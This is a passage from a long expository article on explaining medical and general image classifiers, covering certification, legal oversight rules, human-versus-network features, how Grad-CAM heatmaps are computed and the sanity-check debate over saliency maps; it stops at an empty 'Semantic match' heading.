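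An independent test can show whether a predicted label is correct, but classifiers tend to be most useful where no such test is available. DeGrave and colleagues mention that COVID-19 classifiers could be used where laboratory tests are scarce or when a patient's negative test result looks doubtful. In both cases, the doctor lacks a trustworthy answer to compare with the prediction.

### Can certification replace reasons?

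*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed et al., 2026), a position paper by several dozen researchers, argues that qualified experts should test a classifier's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, and certify it if it does well. The paper compares this to the use of acetaminophen (paracetamol), which doctors have prescribed safely for decades because clinical tests showed that it works, although nobody fully understands how. Users could rely on the certificate, as patients rely on a doctor without knowing any pharmacology. Researchers would keep studying the model's inner workings as a separate scientific project.

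The paper argues for certificates over post-hoc explanations partly because of three gaps it identifies in explanations of deep networks. One, which it calls the knowledge gap, is the difference between developers' technical terms and the terms experts use. A pathologist classifies tissue by its structure and by the World Health Organization's categories, but a heatmap only shows which parts of the image may have influenced the prediction. In mammography, even a good heatmap may just highlight a lesion the radiologist has already found, when she needs to decide whether to take a biopsy.

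The interpretation gap is the difference between an explanation and what the model did. A radiologist may assume that the highlighted pixels show diseased tissue when the model was responding to an invisible imaging artefact. Such an explanation is unfaithful, and readers make the problem worse by assuming that the model used the same evidence they would have used.

The validation gap is the difference between the correlations a model finds and the causes that matter for a decision. For example, a model might use patients' social and economic circumstances to predict how they will respond to a treatment. The prediction may be accurate, but a doctor choosing a physical treatment needs to know about the disease.

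The knowledge gap is close to the semantic gap, and it gives good reason to doubt that developers' explanations will help doctors. The validation gap is a weaker objection to explanations. If a faithful explanation revealed that a prediction depended on a letter in the corner of an X-ray, it would be useful, because a hospital would want to know that before buying the classifier.

The drug analogy also has a weakness. A paracetamol tablet contains the same substance in every hospital, so trial results carry over fairly well. A classifier's weights stay the same too, but its input changes with the equipment and staff. Borra and colleagues describe a study of prostate scans from 13 European centres in which the AUC fell by a modest 0.05 on average when researchers tested models on data from other makes of scanner or other protocols. The COVID-19 classifiers' AUC fell far more, and a certificate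 based on their first test, with an AUC above 0.99, would have been badly misleading at the next hospital.

Certification would be more reliable if classifiers were tested at every hospital and after every change of equipment, but a test at a new hospital can still miss a shortcut that works there too. For example, if more men than women have the disease at both the original hospital and the new one, a classifier that uses sex as a clue could do well in both tests while giving infected women scores that are too low. An auditor could check for this by comparing the results for men and women, but would first need a reason to suspect it, which an explanation of the classifier's predictions can provide.

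DeGrave and colleagues concluded from their study that explainable AI should be a prerequisite for using such models in clinics. This conflicts with the position of Afroogh and colleagues less than it seems to. DeGrave and colleagues used explanations to audit the classifiers before anyone relied on them, and checked the explanations by editing images. Afroogh and colleagues accept that such tools are useful for finding faults in a model, but object to giving explanations to users as grounds for trust. Trials with clinicians are needed to settle whether that helps or harms. The remedies that DeGrave and Janizek suggested to Physics World would also suit a certification scheme: each hospital should contribute both positive and negative images, clinicians should help to identify possible shortcuts, and someone should audit a model before others use it elsewhere.

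A certificate might establish that a classifier is right for 95 patients in 100, but a doctor can't use it to determine whether a particular patient is one of the other five. A patient with a missed melanoma may not find out for years, whereas someone who takes paracetamol for a fever will know within hours whether the fever has gone down.

### What if experts disagree with each other?

The expert's judgement, used so far as the standard for checking predictions, may itself be unreliable. Shi and colleagues gave three experienced ecologists 158 of their habitat photographs without the labels, which surveyors had assigned on site. The ecologists identified 55.7%, 51.3% and 63.7% of the habitats, while the best classifier identified 63.9%. The most successful ecologist had worked on the survey for years and probably knew the material better than the others.

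The researchers also measured how closely the answers agreed, using the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement by chance. The coefficient ranged from 0.51 to 0.55 between pairs of ecologists and from 0.49 to 0.55 between the classifier and each ecologist, so the classifier disagreed with the ecologists about as much as they disagreed with each other.

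Repeating the identification is therefore a poor way to verify a habitat label. An ecologist who overruled the classifier whenever she disagreed with it would only match her own accuracy, which was no better than the classifier's and in two cases clearly worse.

It is reasonable to expect checkable reasons from a classifier even when experts disagree about the answer, because experts can give each other such reasons. One ecologist can point to a plant in the foreground, and another can reply that the plant grows in both habitats and that the soil would distinguish them. They may still not agree, but they can see what they disagree about. When an ecologist disagrees with a classifier that gives only a label, she can't tell whether it detected a plant she missed or responded to the colour of the sky.

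Some of the disagreement in this test came from the photographs rather than the ecologists. Surveyors in the field also consider soil, climate, management and the species present, and may return in another season. The photographs, which the surveyors took to help them find the plots again, contain little of this information. A site visit could close this sensory gap. The correct habitat was among the classifier's first three suggestions for 87.3% of the photographs, compared with 79.6% for the best ecologist. A person at the site could therefore use the classifier's suggestions as a shortlist and check each one against the soil and plants.

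The objection does point to a limit on what stated reasons can achieve. The people who labelled satellite images of the fields near Munich often disagreed about which labels to use. When experts use a word differently, a reason containing that word will satisfy only some of them, even if it is perfectly faithful.

### What the law requires

European and American law both address human checks on software, but neither gives doctors a general right to a reason they can check for each prediction an image classifier makes.

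Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while the systems are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override it, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answer. The article mentions interpretation tools as something to take into account but doesn't require them for every prediction. A hospital could give a radiologist accurate performance figures for a COVID-19 classifier and full authority to overrule it, and she would still not know when a letter on the X-ray had produced the score.

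These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for systems used in listed areas, such as recruitment and education, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety legislation. The AI Act as adopted in 2024 placed most diagnostic software in the second group.

An exemption in American law comes closer to describing how to verify the reason for a prediction. Section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in 2016, excludes some software that supports clinical decisions from the definition of a medical device, and so from regulation as one. Among other conditions, the software must let health professionals "independently review the basis" of its recommendations, so that they need not rely primarily on those recommendations.

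Another condition excludes any software intended to acquire, process or analyse a medical image. A melanoma classifier that works from photographs therefore remains a medical device even if it explains every prediction perfectly. Its developer generally has to show the Food and Drug Administration that it is safe and effective, or substantially equivalent to a device already on the market. For image classifiers, American law thus relies mainly on a regulator to verify the model before a doctor sees any prediction.

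## Features that classifiers use and people do not

Researchers have compared which parts of a picture people and networks rely on, and which pictures each group treats as similar, to find out how often a classifier's features correspond to something an expert can see.

### Which parts of a picture matter

*Dissonance Between Human and Machine Understanding* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2019) compared people with three ImageNet classifiers on 300 photographs that all three classifiers had labelled correctly. The researchers divided each photograph into 50 segments. Sixty-eight crowd workers saw labelled photographs and clicked the segments that helped them identify the object, starting with the most important. Five workers did this for each photograph. The researchers then used SHAP to estimate how much each segment contributed to the classifiers' scores.

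People and two of the classifiers largely agreed on which segments mattered. In easy photographs, people chose 89% of the top five segments for Inception-V3 and 87% of those for Inception-ResNet-V2, but only 43% of those for VGG19, an older and less accurate network. People and the classifiers agreed much less on the order of importance. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones, was never above 0.31.

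The researchers then tested which order was more useful by showing another 309 workers the segments one at a time and asking them to guess the object. Within five segments, the workers recognised 62 photographs in Inception-ResNet-V2's order but only 33 in the order people had chosen. They recognised 21 and 16 in the other two networks' orders. In a photograph of women in kimonos, people had chosen pieces of the garment, while the classifiers' top segments also included faces and hands. Patches of patterned cloth could be curtains, but next to a face they are probably clothes.

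The clicks record what people think they use, so they do not show that people ignore faces when they recognise a kimono. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that people may use more context than they realise. They also had not asked the first group to pick segments that would help someone else guess.

Recording eye movements avoids part of this problem. In *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder*, Müller, Thoß and colleagues (2023) took 60 photographs of lighthouses, windmills, offices, dining rooms, deserts and wheat fields and blacked out all but the most important 5% of each. They chose the 5% in four ways. One used where 25 people in an earlier study had looked while classifying the photograph, and another used what those people had outlined as most relevant. The other two used heatmaps of a 152-layer ResNet's answers, computed with Grad-CAM and XRAI.

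In the first experiment, 24 people saw a label for one second and then a segment, and pressed a key to say whether the two matched. This was sometimes too easy, as when a dark square followed the label "desert", so the second experiment, with 24 new people, used only similar categories as wrong labels, such as "windmill" for a lighthouse. In the third, 32 of the same people rated from 1 to 10 how well each segment showed its category. Finally, the ResNet classified the segments, and its answer counted as correct if the right category was among its top five out of 365.

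| How the visible 5% was chosen | People's errors, experiment 1 | People's errors, experiment 2 | People's rating, experiment 3 | ResNet correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's gaze | 6.0% | 7.7% | 7.9 | 13.3% |
| People's outlines | 7.1% | 7.8% | 7.8 | 31.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 9.5% | 12.0% | 7.0 | 15.0% |
| XRAI | 13.2% | 14.4% | 6.3 | 16.7% |

Here people did better with segments that came from other people, whereas Zhang and colleagues found the opposite. The most likely explanation is that the gaze and outline segments included a lot of the surroundings, while the crowd workers had clicked mainly on the object.

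The two heatmap methods also differed widely within these averages. In the second experiment, people made errors on 15.0% of lighthouses and windmills with Grad-CAM and 7.5% with XRAI, but on 6.0% of offices and dining rooms with Grad-CAM and 16.2% with XRAI. Grad-CAM often showed only the base of a lighthouse, but in dining rooms it tended to show the dishes on the table, while XRAI showed chair seats or a window. Because both methods explained the same answers from the same network, any estimate of how much a network differs from people depends heavily on the method used to find out what the network relied on.

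The ResNet did best with the areas people had outlined, better than with the areas that heatmap methods had identified as most important to it. Perhaps those methods missed what it was using. But a picture that is 95% black is also very unlike its training images, and the network failed on every office and dining room. It did much worse with the gaze segments than with the outlines, although the two covered much the same areas. Müller and colleagues suspect this was because the gaze segments were scattered blobs, which hardly affected people's performance. If so, a network and a person can rely on the same part of a picture and still take different information from it.

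### Texture and invisible patterns

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2019) showed that classifiers trained on ImageNet rely more on texture than people do. Robert Geirhos and colleagues made pictures with the shape of one object and the surface of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. When people gave one of these two answers, they went by shape 96% of the time. A 50-layer ResNet did so 22% of the time. The researchers then trained the network on ImageNet photographs repainted in the styles of various paintings, which made texture useless as a clue, and the network's figure rose to 81%. The network could therefore learn to use shape, but training on ordinary photographs had rarely required it.

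Later work has weakened the claim that classifiers rely mostly on texture. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Dehghani and colleagues, 2023) reported that a very large network favored shape over texture 87% of the time when the two conflicted. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert and colleagues (2025) objected that test images such as a cat with an elephant's skin show only which cue a network favors when two conflict. They instead removed one kind of information at a time from ordinary pictures and found that the networks depended mainly on local shape, the form of small parts of an object. That is closer to how people see, though a person would also notice if the parts were in the wrong places.

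People can see a texture once someone points it out, but some other patterns that classifiers use are invisible to them. Researchers have known since 2013 that a change too small for people to notice can make a classifier give a completely different label, and many regarded this as a malfunction. Ilyas and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that such changes add real evidence for the new label. They took small photographs in ten categories, altered each one imperceptibly until a classifier gave it a randomly chosen label, and recorded that label as the correct one. To a person, the collection looked mislabelled, with dogs called cats and ships called frogs. A new network trained only on this collection still labelled 63% of unaltered test photographs correctly, when guessing would give 10%. Since the visible content of the training pictures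 had nothing to do with their labels, the network must have learned from the invisible changes, and what it learned also applied to ordinary photographs.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li and colleagues, 2023) found that these patterns helped much less when networks learned without labels, for example by filling in missing parts of pictures. Much of their usefulness may therefore come from the way classifiers learn from labels. This makes little difference to an expert checking a classifier, because she can't see the patterns in either case.

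### Which pictures look alike

Researchers can instead compare how people and networks group whole pictures, since knowing which areas matter doesn't explain what a network does with them. In the odd-one-out task, a person sees three pictures and picks the one least like the others. A network can do the same task without retraining. Researchers multiply the feature vectors of each pair of pictures entry by entry and add up the products. The pair with the highest total counts as the most similar, and the remaining picture is the odd one out.

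*Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2025) compares 4.7 million human choices about pictures of 1,854 objects with 20 million choices computed from VGG-16, a classifier trained on ImageNet. The researchers found a short list of properties that predicted each set of choices, with 68 for people and 70 for the network. Two experts judged whether each property concerned meaning, such as being food, or appearance, such as being round, green or stringy. The properties for people mainly concerned meaning. The network's list had many more properties that concerned appearance or mixed the two, such as "green and organic", and four other networks showed the same tendency.

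Most of the network's properties seemed nameable. The experts found only 8.6% of them unclear, compared with 7.4% of the human ones. However, the method favours nameable properties because it describes each object as a sum of a few properties that cannot cancel each other out. A closer comparison also showed that the network's properties matched the human ones only approximately. A name that suits the top ten pictures for a property may not suit the rest.

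In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) used the same task to make networks represent images more as people do. Human choices are expensive to collect, so they first built a "teacher" network to imitate them. They adjusted an existing vision model's feature vectors with a single linear transformation, $x' = Wx + b$, until its choices resembled people's. The teacher also had to reproduce how uncertain people were. It agreed with 61.7% of new human choices, close to the maximum of about 67% that disagreement among people allows.

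The teacher then sorted the ImageNet photographs into clusters, and the researchers drew sets of three photographs, two from one cluster and one from another. For each set, the teacher gave a probability $p$ to each pair's being the most similar. Other networks, the "students", computed their own probabilities $q$, and training adjusted their weights to reduce

$$L = \sum_{\text{pairs}} p \ln\frac{p}{q} + \lambda \lVert \theta^* - \theta \rVert^2$$

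averaged over many sets. The first term is zero when the student agrees with the teacher. The second penalises the student for moving its weights $\theta$ far from their original values $\theta^*$, so that it keeps what it already knew.

Suppose the pictures show a lizard, a dog and a fern. The teacher gives 0.7 to lizard and dog, 0.2 to lizard and fern, and 0.1 to dog and fern, while the student gives 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. The first term is then about 0.34, and training will move the student's features for the lizard closer to those for the dog. Something similar happened in one standard classifier. Its features for lizards at first resembled those for some plants and fruits, because of similar textures, colours or backgrounds, but after this training they resembled those for other animals.

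To measure the gains, Muttenthaler and colleagues collected new choices from 473 people at three levels of abstraction. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

| Kind of choice | Agreement with people before | Agreement after | How often one person agreed with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between very different categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Within one category | 46–58%, one network 63% | 59–63% | 66% |
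| At the boundary of a category | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

Standard classifiers were excellent at category boundaries, as expected of networks trained on labels. But one of them did barely better than guessing when the categories were very different. It could tell a lizard from a fern but did not treat a lizard as more like a dog than like a fern. Where the students score above the human figure in the top row, it means only that they predicted the majority's choice better than a typical individual did.

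The student models' predictions also became uncertain for the sets that people took longer to decide on. The models got better at recognising a category from a single example in 32 of 40 tests, and their accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points on photographs chosen because classifiers often misclassify them.

All this makes a network's errors and uncertainty easier to predict, but it does not show what the network's features represent. A student network could group lizards with dogs because both are animals or because of some pattern that animal photographs share, and its choices would be the same. The pictures also show everyday objects, which nearly everyone groups in similar ways, whereas a dermatologist and her patient might disagree about which two moles are most alike. Muttenthaler and colleagues note that people's judgements vary between individuals and cultures and contain mistakes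 that a network should perhaps not learn.

### Do larger models see more like people?

The very large network's 87% preference for shape suggests that size helps, but results on other measures give less support for this. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2023), an earlier paper by Muttenthaler and others, found that a network's size and design made almost no difference to its odd-one-out choices, while the training pictures and the training task mattered much more. The 2025 study also tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, general-purpose models that handle text and images. They did about as well as the better vision networks, or slightly better, but substantially worse than the students. Google has since released newer models, so these results are weak evidence about the best systems of 2026.

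*Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?* compared networks with people on much simpler pictures. Networks of various sizes and designs could match human judgements well, but the layer that matched best varied. It was always the last layer in convolutional networks, which slide filters across the picture, but a middle layer in some networks of a newer design that were trained on pictures with captions. Those networks may compute something close to what people perceive and then base their answers on features that are less like it.

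### Errors that look absurd

People can guess why a classifier might call a dog a cat, but not why it would call a kangaroo a bottle. Olmo, Sengupta and Kambhampati (2020), in *Not all Failure Modes are Created Equal*, blamed such errors on the usual loss function, which treats all wrong labels as equally bad. This would also explain why classifiers learn the boundaries between categories well but learn little about how the categories relate.

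Their remedy gives partial credit for similar labels. For a picture of true class $c$, the penalty is

$$L = -\sum_j W_{cj} \ln p_j$$

where $p_j$ is the classifier's score for class $j$ and $W_{cj}$ says how reasonable it would be to mistake $c$ for $j$. Say the picture shows a dog, and the weights are 1 for dog, 0.4 for cat and 0.05 for aeroplane. A classifier that gives 0.8 to cat and 0.1 to each of the others gets a penalty of 2.51. If it gives the 0.8 to aeroplane instead, the penalty is 3.23. The usual formula counts only the score for dog and gives 2.30 in both cases.

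The weights can come from people or from WordNet, a database that arranges nouns in a hierarchy. With WordNet weights, an ImageNet classifier's accuracy fell from 79.7% to 78.7%, but people's average rating of how reasonable its errors were rose from 1.46 to 2.90 on a five-point scale. The raters saw only 50 errors, all far from the true label, so the typical improvement is probably smaller. On another collection, when two versions of a network were both wrong, they gave the same answer in 69% of cases. The retrained version's answer was closer to the truth in 18% of cases and further from it in 13%.

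An understandable error can do as much harm as a strange one, or more. Olmo and colleagues point out that a self-driving car that mistakes a kangaroo for a boy will still stop, although the mistake looks strange. Understandable errors may also be harder to catch. Anyone who sees a dog labelled "aeroplane" will ignore the label, but "benign mole" is a plausible label for many early melanomas. Training a classifier to make understandable errors may make it seem more trustworthy while removing the errors that a user would have noticed anyway.

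### Reliable features without a name

Some features are reliable and not obviously spurious, yet mean nothing to specialists. *Prediction of cardiovascular risk factors from retinal fundus photographs via deep learning* (Poplin et al., 2018) trained a network on photographs of the back of the eye from more than 280,000 patients. The network could tell men's eyes from women's with an AUC of 0.97. Ophthalmologists had looked at such photographs for over a century without knowing that the images could show a patient's sex.

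*AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya and colleagues, 2022) reported that networks could predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays. AUCs on chest X-rays were between 0.91 and 0.99, including at hospitals that had supplied no training images. Radiologists know of no sign that would let them do the same. The researchers tested the obvious explanations, such as body mass and differences in disease, and none came close to explaining the result. The networks still predicted race well when images had been filtered so heavily that a radiologist could not tell they were X-rays.

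Sex is partly anatomical, so it isn't surprising that men's and women's eyes differ in ways nobody had noticed. But race is a social category, so the networks must be detecting something correlated with it. Some of what they detect may not be in the body, since Lotter (2024), in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays*, found that the way staff take and process the images affects these predictions.

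A classifier for some disease could use a patient's sex or race as a clue without anyone being able to see it. This risk is why it matters that classifiers can predict sex from retinal photographs, even though nobody needs a photograph to find out a patient's sex. A hospital could respond by forbidding such features, teaching doctors to recognise them, or accepting predictions without a reason people can understand.

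Banning a feature is most attractive when the feature is race, because a classifier that has learned from unequal care could repeat it. But a feature is hard to ban when nobody can identify it. Developers can train a network until race is hard to recover from its feature vector, but this may also remove information about disease. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang and colleagues, 2024) found that such corrections reduced the differences in error rates between groups on data like the training data, but the benefit often disappeared at other hospitals. Banning every feature that people cannot name would sacrifice much more. It might have ruled out the classifier in *An automated COVID-19 triage pipeline using artificial intelligence based on chest radiographs*, which recognised the disease on 17 chest X-rays that the original radiology reports had described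 as normal.

In at least one case, doctors have learned to use features found by studying a classifier. In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (2023), Delavari and colleagues studied heatmaps and similar visualisations from a network that predicted sex from retinal photographs, and listed 14 differences between men's and women's eyes that it might be using. They tested all 14 on new photographs, then tested the nine that passed on another set, where five held up. For example, men's eyes had more branching blood vessels in the upper outer part of the retina and a darker area around the optic nerve. The researchers then taught these signs to 26 ophthalmologists, who had previously done no better than chance or than people without medical training. After the training, they did much better.

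Of the three responses, only this one narrows the semantic gap, because it turns a nameless feature into a concept that a doctor can look for. It is slow, though, and confirming five signs for a single label took several independent collections of photographs. It also shows only that the signs exist in people's eyes. The network may depend partly on other signs that nobody has found, so a doctor who checks the five could approve a prediction that the network made on different grounds. Some features may be impossible to teach because they consist of faint differences across thousands of pixels that people could not see even after being told about them.

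Accepting the prediction keeps all of the classifier's accuracy and requires no new science, but a doctor can't tell when race has affected a diagnosis because she can't see race in the X-ray herself. To find out, the hospital would have to compare error rates between groups of patients. That requires enough patients in each group, reliable records of who belongs to which, and the right answers to check the predictions against. A patient's sex is already on file, but Poplin and colleagues also used retinal photographs to predict who would have a heart attack or another major cardiac event within five years, with an AUC of only 0.70. A doctor has to decide whether to treat such a patient long before anyone can know if the prediction was right.

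## Heatmaps show where the model looked, not what it saw

The most common way to explain an image classifier's prediction is a heatmap, usually colours laid over the picture. Producing a heatmap requires no concept labels, and heatmaps helped DeGrave and colleagues discover that COVID-19 classifiers were relying on letters and arrows. But a heatmap shows only a location, whereas an expert giving a reason also names a property, such as a ragged edge.

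### How Grad-CAM computes a heatmap

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced one of the most widely used methods. It starts from the network's last feature maps, which respond to large patterns such as parts of objects but still record where each pattern occurred. To explain the score for a class $c$, a program takes four steps:

1. It runs the picture through the network and stores the last feature maps, $A^k$, and the class's score before the softmax, $y^c$.
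2. For each position $(i,j)$ in each map, it computes the gradient $\partial y^c / \partial A^k_{ij}$, which is how fast the score would rise if the value at that position rose slightly.
3. It averages the gradients over the $Z$ positions of each map, which gives one weight per map:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

4. It multiplies each map by its weight, adds the maps together position by position, and replaces any negative result with zero (the ReLU function):

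$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\right)$$

The program then enlarges $L^c$ to the size of the picture and displays it in colour.

The invented lesion classifier had feature values of 2.0, 0.5 and 1.0, with weights for melanoma of 1.2, −0.4 and 0.6. Suppose each value is the average of a feature map with four positions. Raising one position by 1 raises the average by a quarter, so the gradient at every position is a quarter of the feature's weight. The three values of $\alpha$ are therefore 0.3, −0.1 and 0.15.

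| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map of feature 1 ($\alpha$ = 0.3) | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Map of feature 2 ($\alpha$ = −0.1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Map of feature 3 ($\alpha$ = 0.15) | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Weighted sum | 1.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| Heatmap | 1.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |

The four weighted sums add up to 2.8, which is the classifier's sum for melanoma. In a network that ends in an average and a weighted sum, Grad-CAM therefore divides the score exactly among the positions, apart from the last step. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues had already proposed this division, but their method only worked on networks with that ending. Rebuilding and retraining VGG-16, another common network, to end this way raised its error rate by about three percentage points. Grad-CAM works on many other convolutional networks without changes to them, but its weights are then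 only approximate.

The last step hides evidence against the class. Selvaraju and colleagues included it to show only the regions that support the class, because without it the heatmaps sometimes highlighted other things too. But it makes the bottom right corner, which counts against melanoma, look the same as a patch of skin that made no difference. The maps are also coarse. In a 50-layer ResNet they have 7 by 7 positions, each standing for a square of 32 by 32 pixels.

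Perturbation methods change the picture and record how the score changes, so they don't need access to the network's feature maps or gradients. The simplest covers one patch at a time. LIME hides many random combinations of segments and fits a weighted sum to the resulting scores, so that each segment's weight estimates its contribution. SHAP approximates each segment's Shapley value, a quantity from game theory. This value is how much revealing the segment changes the score, averaged over all possible orders of revealing the segments. Suppose a classifier's score for melanoma is 0.1 with both halves of a lesion hidden, 0.5 with only the left half visible, 0.3 with only the right half visible and 0.9 with both visible. The left half adds 0.4 if it is revealed first and 0.6 if it is revealed second, so its Shapley value is 0.5. The right half's value is 0.3, and the two values add up to the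 total rise of 0.8.

These methods are slower than Grad-CAM because they run the classifier many times, while Grad-CAM needs only one forward pass and part of a backward pass. LIME and SHAP usually try only a sample of the possible combinations, so two runs on the same picture can give different results. Cinà, Fernandez-Llaneza and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing confirmation bias in feature attribution methods via semantic match*, add that the results depend on what replaces the hidden parts, and that different methods often give different explanations for the same input.

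### What a highlighted region leaves open

In the worked example, the top right and bottom left corners both have a value of 0.6, although feature 1 produced one and feature 3 the other. Grad-CAM adds up the features at each position, so the heatmap shows only their total. Suppose feature 1 responded to ragged edges and feature 3 to the ink that surgeons use to mark skin. If both occurred in the same corner, nobody could tell from the heatmap which had raised the score. Perturbation methods have the same limitation, because hiding a segment removes its colour, texture and outline together.

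Cinà and colleagues reprint a well-known example from Cynthia Rudin's *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019). It shows a photograph of a dog with two heatmaps, one for the class "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". The husky heatmap highlights the snout and a paw, and the flute heatmap is almost identical. The heatmaps therefore don't show what the classifier recognised in those areas. Most people would take the husky heatmap to mean that the classifier had recognised the dog by its face, but the same reasoning would imply that it had also recognised a flute there.

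The example shows that "the face mattered" doesn't imply "the classifier recognised a husky's face". Both heatmaps may still be correct, because the features that raised the husky score and those that raised the flute score may have occurred in the same places. Heatmaps for different classes don't always look alike. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, Grad-CAM highlighted the cat for "tiger cat" and the dog for "boxer".

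A reader also has to guess which alternative labels the heatmap is meant to rule out. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) gives the example of a heatmap that highlights a dog's fur. The texture of the fur might explain why the label is "husky" and not "shih-tzu", but it would not explain why the label is "dog" and not "cat".

Heatmaps are therefore better for exposing bad reasons than for confirming good ones. If a heatmap highlights a letter in the corner of an X-ray, a radiologist needn't know whether the classifier used the letter's shape, brightness or position, because none of these is a sign of disease. If it highlights the lungs, the radiologist may not be able to tell whether the classifier used cloudiness, which would be a sound reason, or sharpness, which would not, because both could produce the same heatmap. Sharpness is one of the shortcuts that Zhang, Griner and colleagues found.

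### Heatmaps from untrained networks

Selvaraju and colleagues noted that Grad-CAM could locate the cat but left it unclear why the network had called it a tiger cat. To add detail, they multiplied the heatmap by the output of Guided Backpropagation, a method that traces gradients back to individual pixels and sets negative ones to zero along the way. The result, Guided Grad-CAM, showed the cat's stripes, pointed ears and eyes, the same features a person would mention.

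Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether such details depend on anything the network has learned. In one test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from last to first, and recomputed the heatmaps along the way. In another, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them. This network could only guess the labels of new pictures. If a heatmap reflects what a network has learned about the classes, it should look quite different for these networks than for one trained normally.

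Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed the first test because their heatmaps hardly changed when every weight was random. These heatmaps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines in any picture without training. The stripes and ears in Guided Grad-CAM's heatmaps were in the photograph, but the heatmaps were poor evidence that the network had used those features.

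Integrated Gradients adds up gradients as a blank image gradually turns into the picture. Its heatmap still showed the outline of a bird after several groups of layers were given random weights, although the pattern of pixels that counted for and against the class had changed entirely. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst judging by eye could mistake such a heatmap for a legitimate explanation.

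Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the outcome depends on the pictures. A handwritten digit is the only object in its picture, so a good heatmap will highlight it, but a heatmap from an untrained network may too, because there is nothing else to respond to. Similarity between the two heatmaps then reveals little about the method. Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which the right heatmap would differ from an untrained network's. In one, they put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from the first of two lists, here the espresso. Guided Backpropagation highlighted both photographs for an untrained network but only the espresso for the trained one.

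This is good evidence that Guided Backpropagation can respond to training, which the 2018 results had put in doubt. It is less reassuring for someone who has to check a prediction. A photograph of a mole usually shows one object in the middle, so it is more like the digit than like the espresso or the baboon. If a trained and an untrained network would produce the same heatmap of the mole, a dermatologist learns nothing about the classifier from it, whether the method or the photograph causes the match.

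Yona and Greenfeld also suggested that the tests might be too easy to pass to help in choosing between methods. A program that drew random blotches would pass both, because its heatmaps would change every time. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) therefore calls the tests necessary but not sufficient. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses the weight test only as a complement to other measures, in response to the criticism in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022).

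The result can also depend on how researchers measure similarity. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), the heatmaps built into one classifier had a cosine similarity of 0.963 to those it produced after its weights were randomized, where 1 would mean no change in the pattern. They failed by that measure but passed by another, because the most important tenth of the patches overlapped by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. Smooth heatmaps without negative values tend to have high cosine similarity whatever they highlight.

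### How experts explain pictures to each other

Pazzani, Soltani and colleagues (2022), in *Expert-Informed, User-Centric Explanations for Machine Learning*, compared heatmaps with experts' explanations. After several years of reading bird guides and journals of radiology and ophthalmology, they had never seen a heatmap used to explain a picture except in articles about deep learning. Experts draw labelled arrows. In one example, a radiologist used differently coloured arrows and arrowheads to mark a small pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) and thickened septa.

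They also recorded experts at work. A birdwatcher identified a Bell's vireo from a photograph and circled the legs, bill, eye, wing and tail, much as a heatmap might have highlighted them. The birdwatcher also described what to notice about each part, including that the legs were thicker than a warbler's, the bill was slightly thicker too, and the ring around the eye was broken. The birdwatcher added that the bird was most likely to be confused with a gray vireo, which lacks the greenish tint on the back and wings. These comparisons show which other species each property rules out, which the heatmap of the husky's fur did not.

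In a survey, 21 expert birdwatchers rated labelled arrows and Grad-CAM heatmaps on a scale from 1 to 7. The median rating for emphasising the right areas was 7 for the arrows and 3 for the heatmaps. The arrows marked what matters for identifying the bird. The heatmaps could be rated lower and still accurately show what had mattered to the classifier, because it may have relied on different areas.

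A second experiment tested whether naming a feature helps people learn more than only showing its location. The researchers taught 336 students to tell apart pairs of similar birds. As feedback, one group saw labelled arrows pointing to features of the birds, and another saw ideal heatmaps that the researchers had drawn by hand over the same features. The students with labelled arrows needed significantly fewer attempts to learn each pair, while those with heatmaps did no better than students who had no explanation.

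Pazzani and colleagues conclude that explanations should answer "what" as well as "where", and propose judging an explanation by whether people can distinguish it from an expert's. That is a reasonable standard for teaching people about birds, but it measures an explanation's plausibility, not its faithfulness to the network. In their demonstration, they trained two networks on the same photographs from different random starting weights, and each network's heatmap highlighted only one of the two marks birdwatchers use to identify the species. They argue that users should hear about both marks. But a user trying to verify one network's reason would then check a mark the network may have ignored.

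### Semantic match

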